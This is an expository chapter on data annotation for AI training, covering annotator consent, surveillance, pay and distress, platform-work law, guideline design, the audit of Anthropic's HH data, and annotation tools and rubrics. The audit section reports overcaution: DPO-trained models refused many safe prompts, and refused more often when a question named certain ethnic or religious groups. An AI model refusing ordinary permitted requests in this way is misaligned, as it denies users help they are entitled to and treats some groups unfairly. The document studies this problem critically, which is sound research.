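Suppose an annotator who supplied 300 of a reward model's 33,000 training comparisons asks for them to be deleted. Before training, the dataset's makers can delete them if they kept a record of who wrote which. Deleting them after training doesn't change the model, because each comparison has already slightly altered the same set of parameters. The language model was then trained to score well with that reward model, and the developer may have used the language model's answers to train another model. The only certain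 way to remove the comparisons' influence is to repeat all of this training without them, which a developer is unlikely to do for one person and about 1 per cent of the data.

Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. An annotator would struggle to check whether this had worked. If their 300 comparisons favoured cautious answers, the model would probably be about as cautious without them, because other people's comparisons favoured caution too. For the same reason, a single annotator's comparisons reveal little about them through the model. Demonstrations and written explanations carry a greater privacy risk, because a model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data, including a personal story.

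Public release makes withdrawal even harder, because the makers can delete only their own copy. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent stops future use but doesn't make earlier use unlawful. People also have a right to erasure, but according to *Twitter’s AI plans hit with 9 more GDPR complaints*, an announcement by the privacy group noyb, AI providers largely claim that they can't comply once their systems have ingested the data.

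An honest offer to let annotators withdraw their data needs a deadline. A project can leave a few weeks between an annotator's last task and the first training run, and keep the key that links people to their work until then. After that, it must either keep the key or destroy it. Destroying it protects annotators if someone steals the data, but the project can then no longer remove their work from later versions of the dataset. Either way, what the project tells annotators at the start matters more than their right to withdraw later.

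### Working for an unnamed client

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese article from 凤凰网, describes the experience of a writer it calls Katya, which is not her real name. After losing marketing work to AI, she found a job training it through Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed rubrics, spending hours on each task. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was helping to train or what the project was for.

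The same secrecy is routine at Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* is based on more than 50 in-depth interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier's projects had code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and most workers did not know who the clients were. One said the company strictly forbade workers to discuss their suspicions.

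Annotators cannot find out which developer's model they are judging, but the developer can learn a good deal about them. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to give customers a contributor's name, location, education and experience to match people with projects.

An ethics committee can require changes before a study recruits anyone, and participants can complain to it if something goes wrong. But its influence ends with the study, and a company that later downloads the dataset has made no promise to the participants. A project without a committee can also be open with participants, as OpenAssistant was with its volunteers.

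### Users whose chats become data

After Mercor ended Katya's first project, it offered her another, rating conversations between a chatbot and real users. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. They may not have expected a stranger to read their conversations, depending on the terms they had accepted and whether they had read them.

Public collections of chats differ widely in what users agreed to. ShareGPT began in late 2022 as a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a web link that people could share. In 2023 the makers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained it on about 70,000 conversations gathered from ShareGPT. The users had chosen to let other people read their chats, but nobody had asked them about training. Copies of the scraped chats then circulated on dataset-sharing sites, where they remained even if a user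 deleted the original link.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues built WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations released in 2024, by offering free access to OpenAI's models through a public web page. People had to agree to the collection and sharing of their conversations before they could start. Asking for consent is much better than scraping, but some users could refuse more easily than others. An American could use ChatGPT's free version instead. Many of WildChat's users were in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer its service, and they had fewer alternatives.

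WildChat's users could not consent for the other people they wrote about. The dataset's makers removed the personal details that their software detected, but *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) still found identifying information in places where people might not expect it, including 48 per cent of translation requests. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation also shares whatever it contains about the sender.

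ShareLM, a browser plugin described by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend in 2024, gives people more control over the chats they donate to open research. They can rate answers and delete any conversation before it leaves their computer. People who install such a plugin give clearer consent, but they are unlikely to resemble chatbot users in general.

Commercial chatbots have far more users, and most of them never actively choose whether their chats are used for training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. In late August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats. The switch was already on, and leaving it on also extended storage from 30 days to five years. At OpenAI, clicking thumbs up or down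 could make the whole conversation available for training even if the user had opted out.

| Source | What users knew | What they could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Other people could read a chat they shared | Sharing, but nobody offered a choice about training |
| WildChat | The makers would collect and share their chats | Everything, by giving up the free access |
| ShareLM | They were donating chats to research | Any single chat, before it left their computer |
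| Chatbots that train by default | Whatever they noticed in the terms or a pop-up | Future training, by changing a setting |

European regulators doubt that consent can work at all for scraped data. Web scraping often happens without people's knowledge, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board adopted for public consultation in July. The board's reasoning, as the law firm Sidley explains it in *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), is that developers usually have no direct relationship with the people in scraped data and can rarely identify them to ask for consent.

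The usual alternative to consent is the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which requires an organisation to have a lawful aim, a real need for the data and a good case that its aim outweighs the rights of the people concerned. A chatbot company would struggle to argue that it cannot ask users for consent, because it can ask them on screen.

### The complaints against Outlier

Collecting annotators' own data raises the same question of whether people can refuse. On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI over the tracking of workers on Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Each complaint concerns one worker, and two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. No single regulator takes the lead because Scale has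 no main office in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).

In its complaints, noyb first alleges that advertising and analytics tools tracked people as they worked. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), a record of one Dutch worker's network traffic from 22 May showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and others. The French complaint alleges that one tool, Fullstory, logged cursor activity and typing. Second, noyb objects to the repeated face scans that a company called Persona uses to check workers' identities. Third, it alleges that Scale never answered workers who asked for copies of their data.

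On 28 October, Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and needs its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. noyb has asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines, but none had ruled by 3 November.

Scale's own documents confirm some of the practices, though not that they are unlawful. Its 2025 policy says it may keep facial measurements for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction and may share personal information with advertising networks for marketing. The policy bases identity checks on legitimate interests. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a notice about screen monitoring does the same. On some projects, Scale captures the worker's screen about once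 a minute, which can include other tabs and private notifications. Workers may refuse, but then they cannot start or continue paid sessions on those projects. Consent on such terms would be hard to call free, which may be why Scale does not rely on it for this monitoring.

Some checks protect the dataset. A nurse could pass the screening test and then sell the account to someone with no medical training, who would then label answers about drug doses. An advertising tracker wouldn't detect this, so Scale will find the tracker harder to defend as necessary. Storing identity data also creates a risk. In April 2026, Bindley (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that workers were suing Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data.

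### What an hour of work pays

An advertised hourly rate covers only the hours that the company counts. Annotators also read instructions, take qualification tests and wait for tasks, often without pay. The effective wage includes that time:

effective wage = hourly rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Unpaid hours lower a worker's effective wage. Someone who works 30 hours at $20 an hour and another 10 hours unpaid earns an average of $15 an hour. AlgorithmWatch reports the case of John, a British student who took work at Outlier for $15 an hour, a few cents above the UK minimum wage. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned about $11.25 an hour, well below the minimum.

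Such gaps appear to be common among US data workers. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, the median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid time was 29 hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. A person with the median wage and hours who also waited three unpaid hours a week would earn $13.59 an hour. With eight unpaid hours of waiting, they would earn $11.76. Just over half of respondents were not paid for the tests that qualified them for jobs.

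These percentages are rough, because the organisers recruited through worker networks and social media, which probably attracted people with complaints, and because a few of the published figures contradict each other. The percentages are still useful for showing which hours a project's budget tends to leave out.

Specialists can earn many times more than other data workers. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more for highly qualified professionals, but also describes the work as insecure. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that many Kenyan data workers earn just a few dollars a day.

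Workers with high pay rates and good records are still not guaranteed income the following week. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and several days later a manager announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. She accepted a second project from Mercor on a Sunday evening, when she had 45 minutes to sign the contract and join an introductory call, and then worked until she had to sleep.

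A larger cut came in late 2025, when Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor then offered workers a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, a fall of 24 per cent. Mercor attributed the lower rate to steadier work and higher limits on hours. Someone who had been working 20 hours a week would need to work just over 26 to earn the same amount.

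Companies can also suspend individual workers. In the US survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost three months of work over an alleged breach of the rules and received only what looked like an automated reply. A manager eventually restored the account, which led the worker to believe that software had flagged it by mistake.

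Long chains of suppliers make it harder to know who should remedy harm to workers. Sama, a company that employed data workers in Kenya for clients including Meta and OpenAI, faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and psychological harm. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Sama was winding down. A failed supplier may have no money left to pay workers' claims, and the developer that used their labels never employed them. Developers can reduce this risk by setting minimum pay in their contracts, including pay for training and waiting time, and by accepting liability if the supplier fails.

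### Distressing material

Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day in Kenya labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job writing AI sex bots' messages. He told Koebler that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and that the work damaged his marriage. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health support and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Most safety projects are less extreme, but they still expose people to harmful text.

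Employers asked 70 per cent of the US respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or change projects, but 11 per cent said they would lose their jobs if they did not sign. Some who could opt out feared there would be no other tasks. A signature under those conditions shows that the employer gave a warning, but it is little evidence that the worker had a choice.

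Sixty-two per cent of respondents had no mental health services through their employer, 22 per cent had access to online therapy and only 1 per cent had a time limit on sensitive work. One contractor described having to ask a team leader for permission to leave a task. A project can avoid much of this problem by paying for skipped items, capping daily exposure to sensitive material and guaranteeing other work at the same rate. These measures cost money and may leave fewer people willing to label the worst material, so the project has to budget for them before recruitment begins.

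### New rules for platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding standards for platform work, including online data labelling. Governments that ratify it must make sure workers' legal status depends mainly on how they work and get paid, whatever their contracts call them. They must also make sure employees receive at least the minimum wage, but for self-employed workers they only have to consider whether a minimum should apply.

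Both groups have several protections, including collective bargaining and safe working conditions. Platforms must also tell people about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them. A worker who loses pay or an account through an automated decision can ask for a written explanation and a review that involves a person. These rights would have helped the Outlier worker who waited three months.

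So far the convention is only guidance for most people in this industry. According to Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, it becomes enforceable in a country only after that country ratifies it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one would not be binding anywhere before June 2027. The United States, home to many of the platforms and their clients, voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained.

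The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires the law to presume that a person is an employee when the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms may not let software suspend or dismiss anyone without a human decision. The directive's data rules also cover genuinely self-employed people. They forbid platforms to use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

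The directive applies to work done in the EU, even for a platform based elsewhere. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and platforms must follow those national laws rather than the directive itself. An Outlier worker in Vienna may therefore gain rights that a colleague doing the same task in Nairobi lacks.

### Whether bad conditions spoil the labels

Annotators often say that poor conditions lower the quality of their work. In the US survey, 69 per cent had to meet average completion times, and more than half of that group thought the targets were often too short to do a task accurately. One worker said they had five minutes of paid time to check a video that could last three hours. Another had two hours to provoke a model into a harmful answer and would be paid nothing if they failed. Paying only for success gives workers a reason to choose easy attacks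 or exaggerate weak results, so the data may overstate some failures and miss those that are harder to elicit.

The causes these workers gave for bad labels are plausible, but the survey did not measure accuracy. Workers also blamed poor instructions and a lack of training, which higher pay alone would not fix.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress might change what annotators prefer, as well as how carefully they judge. Someone who has spent the day reading about abuse might favour an answer that offers immediate comfort over a calm and practical one. Under this hypothesis, the reward gap between two answers can depend on the annotator's temporary state, and the reward model learns an average across the states in which people worked.

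Suppose that annotators choose the comforting answer 50 per cent of the time when rested and 70 per cent of the time under strain, and that they make 60 per cent of their judgements under strain. The dataset will record:

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.62

Collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to 62 per cent, not to the 50 per cent that rested annotators would give. The effects of people's moods would tend to cancel out if they pointed in different directions, but here strain pushes everyone the same way. Checks on agreement would not reveal the problem and might even make strained labels look more reliable, since two strained annotators would agree on this pair 58 per cent of the time (0.70² + 0.30²), compared with 50 per cent for two rested ones.

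Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and less from people who rank ordinary answers. Strain could affect those rankings if the same people rotate between the two kinds of work, or if the answers they rank are distressing. Public datasets rarely include workers' hours, breaks or earlier tasks, which would help to test this.

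Studies of older kinds of crowdwork give little support to the simplest form of the argument that better working conditions produce better data. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, varied what people on Mechanical Turk earned for sorting images and solving word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, checked nine million annotations for signs of fatigue in people who repeated the same tasks for weeks or months, and found that each person's quality stayed very stable.

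Neither study examined distress or asked people to compare long answers from a language model. Quality was stable among people who kept working, but that is little evidence about those who left. The evidence is therefore too weak to promise developers that better pay will produce a better model, but they have a duty to pay fairly regardless.

A project could test for fatigue cheaply by placing similar comparisons at random near the start and end of shifts and checking whether people's choices change. To study distress, it could randomly assign willing annotators to ordinary or upsetting material before they judge the same neutral pairs, with a limit on exposure and full pay for anyone who stops. Both tests require records of when people worked and what they had just seen, and annotators should know about those records before they agree to take part. In the EU, a platform could not simply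 use software to track annotators' moods.

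## Writing the instructions and choosing the form of answer

Instructions for annotators range from a single question to the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. Before writing instructions, a dataset's makers need to decide whether they want annotators to give their own opinions or apply a written standard.

### Opinion or standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "descriptive" annotation, which asks people for their opinions, from "prescriptive" annotation, which asks them to apply a standard. Like a survey, a descriptive dataset shows how far people differ, but developers can't easily use it to train a model that follows one policy. A prescriptive dataset suits that purpose, and outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. In Coyne's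 terms, extension needs a written standard, while people who speak for a community or vote on its behalf need room for their own views. If a dataset's makers don't choose between the two approaches, nobody can tell whether a label records what the annotator believed or a guess about what the researchers wanted.

Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

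| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

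The opinion group's figures imply that its members would have agreed about 67 per cent of the time by chance, so 73.9 per cent is only a small improvement. The people who received the short definition did no better. They also disagreed about much the same posts as the opinion group, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

The detailed guidelines clearly worked as instructions, but high agreement among annotators doesn't show that the guidelines set the right boundary, because 20 people who follow the same bad rule will all make the same mistake.

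### What happened when nobody defined harm

For the harmlessness half of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn, and Anthropic recorded the other as the preferred, "harmless" one. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers doing this kind of work to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and gave them a short list of example topics and little other guidance.

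Bai and colleagues left harm undefined because they wanted to test training methods, not to settle what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They also hoped that varied data and the combined judgment of many annotators would be as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with more checking. They admitted that having annotators pick the worse response was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and advised others to have them pick the better one.

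Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the result. They read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations that the dataset marks as harmless. Of these 4,200 or so:

- 11.8 per cent were acceptable, because the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5 per cent were unhelpful, because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or asked for more information.
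- 43.7 per cent were harmful, and counted as harmless only because the alternative was worse.

The crowdworkers' prompts were just as uneven. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no label for severity, so both kinds of prompt count equally.

A definition of harm would probably have kept out the alphabet soup, but it wouldn't have removed the harmful replies chosen as "harmless", because an annotator who sees two harmful responses must still pick one. The annotators also needed to be able to answer "neither" or judge each response separately. For BeaverTails, another preference dataset, annotators checked every response against 14 categories of harm before ranking it. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45 per cent of its preferred responses were also harmful, but developers can use the labels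 to find and exclude them.

To see what models learn from Anthropic's data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models with DPO on three versions of it: the helpfulness conversations alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version. The filter removed every prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". These prompts made up about 4 per cent of the training data. They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that a model might wrongly refuse and 200 unsafe ones.

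| Model | Safe prompts refused (helpful only / full / filtered) | Unsafe prompts refused (helpful only / full / filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 33.7% / 23.2% | 0.1% / 61.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 16.0% / 17.2% | 1.4% / 44.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 26.0% / 21.4% | 1.0% / 62.5% / 59.3% |

The harmlessness data made the models refuse many more unsafe requests, but also a good number of safe ones. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of these refusals were confused replies. For example, when asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset replied that it was sorry and didn't understand the question. Such replies are to be expected, because nearly half of the preferred replies in the data are failures.

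Refusals also depended on which group a question mentioned. In a second test, the researchers put different identity terms into the same safe questions. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92 per cent of the questions about African Americans and 88 per cent of those about Hispanic people, but only 30 per cent of those with "young" and 20 per cent of those with "older". "Young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness prompts, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts. Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term, so the models had probably learned to treat some groups' names as a sign of harm.

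The audit also has weaknesses. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, and only one of them read each conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the totals were similar (54 acceptable conversations against 60), but agreement between the two sets of labels was only 0.50 by kappa, so the overall proportions are more trustworthy than any single label. The researchers deliberately used small, old models so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. They also trained each model to imitate the preferred replies before using the comparisons, whereas Bai and colleagues relied on a reward model and reinforcement learning. Imitation teaches a model to copy bad "preferred" replies directly, so the audit may overstate what the data did to Anthropic's own models. It is a better guide to what happens when other people reuse the data with a common training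 method.

### What a usable guideline contains

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for the company's customers, usefully tells annotators to rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and to explain any trade-offs. But it defines a harmless response as one that poses no "sort of harm to people, whether physical, mental, or social".

Take the diet plan that suggests 1,200 calories a day and a visit to the doctor. One annotator might call it harmful because somebody could get ill, another because talk of weight can be upsetting, and a third might call it harmless because it mentions a doctor. The order of the criteria makes this worse. Helpfulness comes before harmlessness, so a dangerous plan that does what the user asked should beat a safe one that doesn't. An invented rewrite could say:

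> First judge each response on its own. Mark it "unsafe" if someone who followed it could need medical treatment, but not just because the subject is upsetting or the tone is rude. A plan to lose ten kilograms in a month is unsafe even if it tells the user to see a doctor, because the user may not go. Mark a response "no answer" if it is nonsense, repeats the question or asks for details it doesn't need. Then compare the two. Prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. If both are safe, prefer the more accurate, and if they are equally accurate, the more useful. If neither response is a safe answer, choose "neither". If you can't decide, choose "unsure" and say what you would need to know.

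Someone could reasonably disagree with how the hard case is decided. That is an advantage, because the designers have to defend a decision that each annotator would otherwise have made privately. The separate "no answer" label covers the kind of reply that made up 44.5 per cent of the audited sample. A rule this specific is wrong for annotators who are supposed to decide what harm means. They would need instructions with the same layout but without the definition or the hard case.

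Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate ratings for specific qualities, because people who share the same values can still disagree about what "helpful" means. They also point out that forcing a choice can record a preference the annotator doesn't have. Allowing "neither" and "unsure" helps, but these answers are tempting for someone in a hurry, so the dataset's makers should watch how often each person uses them.

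Expert annotators need guidance too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that projects often leave the criteria unstated, especially for experts, and rely on the reward model to infer them from the annotators' choices. But experts take shortcuts when they judge citations. The paper suggests clearer rubrics, as well as tools that show annotators the key passage in the cited source so that answering carefully takes less work.

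Criteria can also be too narrow. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students write criteria for individual comparisons, and discarded 23 per cent of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific. It dropped another 15 per cent because annotators could not agree on an answer.

The first draft of the instructions never covers everything. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which a data company delivers comparisons over six weeks. The buyer and the company spend the first weeks adjusting the instructions, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones. When annotators disagree under a written standard, either someone misread a rule or the rules have a gap, and the dataset's makers can add the difficult examples to the instructions.

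Most projects don't record which guideline each annotator was using, so *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) has annotators record the one behind each label. If most disputes involve the same guideline, that is the one to rewrite. However, annotators may choose a label first and then look for a guideline that justifies it.

There is less evidence that clear instructions produce better models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when trained on data with clear annotation protocols, but the researchers had also verified and structured that data. They also concluded that some preferences remain ill-defined whatever the protocol.

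### Answering before the AI does

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these features in one interface. Its 599 annotators judged messages that AI agents had drafted for a user, such as a health administrator's email to a school about a child's eye test. Each annotator read the scenario, the user's instruction and two drafts. They ticked one box if a draft leaked sensitive information and another if it left out something relevant, describing the problem in at least six words. Then they compared the drafts on a five-point scale that included a tie, or marked the item "unsure", and explained their answer in at least 12 words.

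Annotators decided for themselves what was sensitive, but had instructions to put privacy first when they chose between drafts. The leak labels therefore record the annotators' opinions, but the preferences are partly a result of the researchers' rule. Using both approaches is reasonable as long as people who reuse the preferences know about the rule.

After an annotator submitted an answer, the page showed an AI-written comparison of the drafts. It listed the information in each draft and the differences between them, without judging what was private or relevant. The annotator could then revise the answer. This order lets people form their own view first, then catch details they missed in long drafts. Everyone followed the same sequence, so the study cannot show how much the delay reduced the comparison's influence. A project could learn something about this by keeping both versions of every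 answer and counting the changes.

The interface also warned annotators who spent less than 90 seconds on an item or gave contradictory answers, for example by preferring the only draft they had marked as leaking. They could dismiss these warnings. Such warnings catch careless mistakes but also push people towards answers that look consistent.

Two annotators agreed about leaks 78.4 per cent of the time (kappa 0.56) and about omissions 75.8 per cent of the time (kappa 0.12). Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa for omissions largely to their rarity. Annotators marked only 16.5 per cent of drafts as omitting something, so chance agreement was about 72 per cent. But by the same figures, when one annotator marked an omission, another would mark it too only about a quarter of the time. The task design probably contributed, because annotators could not see the files and messages the agent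 had read and so mostly noticed an omission when the other draft contained the missing detail.

### The forms of answer compared

| Form | Time | Information gained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written demonstration | Long, because the annotator starts from nothing | A complete answer to imitate | The model copies the writer's mistakes |
| Correction of a draft | Medians of 5.5 to 11 minutes in the onPanda study below | A usable answer and the place where the draft went wrong | The annotator leaves in errors they didn't notice |
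| Pairwise choice | Short, unless the answers need checking | Which of two responses is better | Both are bad, and one still wins |
| Scale | Slightly longer than a choice | How strong a preference is, or how good one response is | People use the same points differently |
| Rubric | Up to hours to write | Criteria for marking any response to the task | Missing or badly weighted criteria |
| Free-text reason | Adds writing to every judgement | Why the annotator chose | Filler, or a reason made up afterwards |

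A pairwise choice carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss. Ranking four responses carries up to about 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders, but the annotator has to read and remember all four.

Scales differ in whether they allow a tie. A five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" has a midpoint, while Anthropic's eight-point scale does not. Bai and colleagues dealt with the lack of a midpoint by discarding the weakest preferences and treating the rest as equally strong.

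*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some evidence that weak preferences may be less reliable. Ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" comparisons. But there were only 75 comparisons, and the percentages imply that 46 were strong preferences and 29 were slight ones, so the gap could easily be chance. Dropping slight preferences also leaves a dataset of easy cases.

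Free-text reasons are worth collecting only if a person or program will read them. Tamber and colleagues tried two ways of rewarding small models for protecting privacy. The first used a reward model trained only on the preferences and leak labels, and the second used a language model that read the full annotations, including the reasons, whenever it compared new answers to the same scenario. The share of one 4-billion-parameter model's answers that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 19.1 per cent to 26.1 per cent with the first method and to 32.6 per cent with the second. The second method also did better for two other models. The reasons may not explain the whole difference, since only the second method had annotations for the specific scenario. The AI judges that scored the test also read human annotations, which may have favoured the second method.

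### Correcting a model's draft

A correction combines features of a demonstration and a comparison, because it produces a good answer and a worse one to compare it with. In ordinary post-editing, the annotator rewrites the model's draft by hand. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at the AI company StepFun for correcting answers token by token. The annotator reads until the first wrong token, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The annotator repeats this until the answer is good enough.

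Three annotators tested onPanda against post-editing and against ranking four drafts. They worked on 21 prompts that asked for descriptions of images. Someone who describes the same picture twice will be faster the second time, so the researchers used a Latin square, a layout in which every person uses every method and every group of prompts goes through every method, but nobody sees a prompt twice. One such layout is:

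| | Prompts 1–7 | Prompts 8–14 | Prompts 15–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | onPanda | Post-editing | Ranking |
| Annotator 2 | Post-editing | Ranking | onPanda |
| Annotator 3 | Ranking | onPanda | Post-editing |

This keeps a fast annotator or an easy group of prompts from favouring one method. The results were:

| | Post-editing | Ranking | onPanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 681 s | 336 s | 330 s |
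| Mean time per prompt | 711 s | 684 s | 516 s |
| Prompts with an acceptable answer | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Comparisons per prompt | 0.95 | 6 | 7.43 |
| Workload, from 0 to 10 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

onPanda halved the median time of post-editing, but the mean, which determines the wage bill, fell by only 27 per cent. Ranking looks as fast as onPanda by the median and much slower by the mean, because reading four long answers to a hard prompt takes a long time. Ranking also cannot produce a good answer if all four drafts are bad. If the aim is answers to imitate, its mean cost is 684 × 21 / 11, or about 1,300 seconds per usable answer.

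Annotators work quickly with onPanda partly because they fix errors early. A model that misidentifies an object will often repeat the mistake, and a post-editor must find every instance. With onPanda, the model usually stays consistent with the first correction. The finished text also remains close to what the model would have written. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, was within 1 per cent of that of the model's own answers, while the perplexity of post-edited text was 36 per cent higher.

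GPT-5.5 chose onPanda's answers over the alternatives in 66.7 per cent of comparisons, but human evaluators chose them over post-edited answers in only 54.8 per cent. The safer conclusion is that onPanda saved time without an obvious loss of quality.

The study had only three annotators, all from the company's own staff, and 21 prompts, so its exact percentages are weakly supported. It compared whole tools, each with its own interface, so differences between the interfaces may have affected the results. Yang and colleagues had not yet tested whether training on the corrections produces a better model. The method also depends on drafts that are mostly right. One annotator found it quicker to check the tokens that onPanda had shaded as improbable, but this could miss mistakes in tokens that had a high probability.

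People don't always agree on where an answer first goes wrong. When four annotators corrected the same 21 drafts, two of them chose exactly the same token 31 per cent of the time, far above the 0.2 per cent expected by chance. Still, a single correction marks only one reasonable place to intervene.

### How experts write rubrics

On some projects, like Katya's at Mercor, experts write the rubrics themselves, while on others a language model drafts the rubric and people revise it. In *RUBAS* (2026), a project on the safety of AI agents, the revised rubrics were generally stricter than the models' drafts, which suggests that people mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or too vague.

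Models can also write rubrics that demand more than the prompt does. *C2* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that separate good answers from bad ones, and the share of its rubrics that went beyond the prompt rose from 12.5 to 18.8 per cent (from 10 to 15 out of 80). A marker using such a rubric would penalise good answers for leaving out things the user never asked for.

A poor rubric misleads people as well as models. In *RubricBench* (2026), people picked the correct response in 92 per cent of pairs when they used human-written rubrics and in 61 per cent when they used rubrics written by Gemini. With the same change of rubrics, Gemini's accuracy fell from 83 to 54 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

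Experts make mistakes in rubrics too, often in the weights. Under the rubric for the landlord question (+5 for dated evidence, +3 for mentioning the country, −2 for promising a win), an answer that does all three scores 6. An honest answer that recommends dated evidence but doesn't mention the country scores 5, so it ranks below the one that promises a win. Each criterion is sensible, and the fault only appears when someone scores a few realistic answers and checks how they rank.

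Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested for this problem. A panel of five votes on whether each criterion is essential, and the criterion's score is:

(votes for "essential" − half the panel) / half the panel

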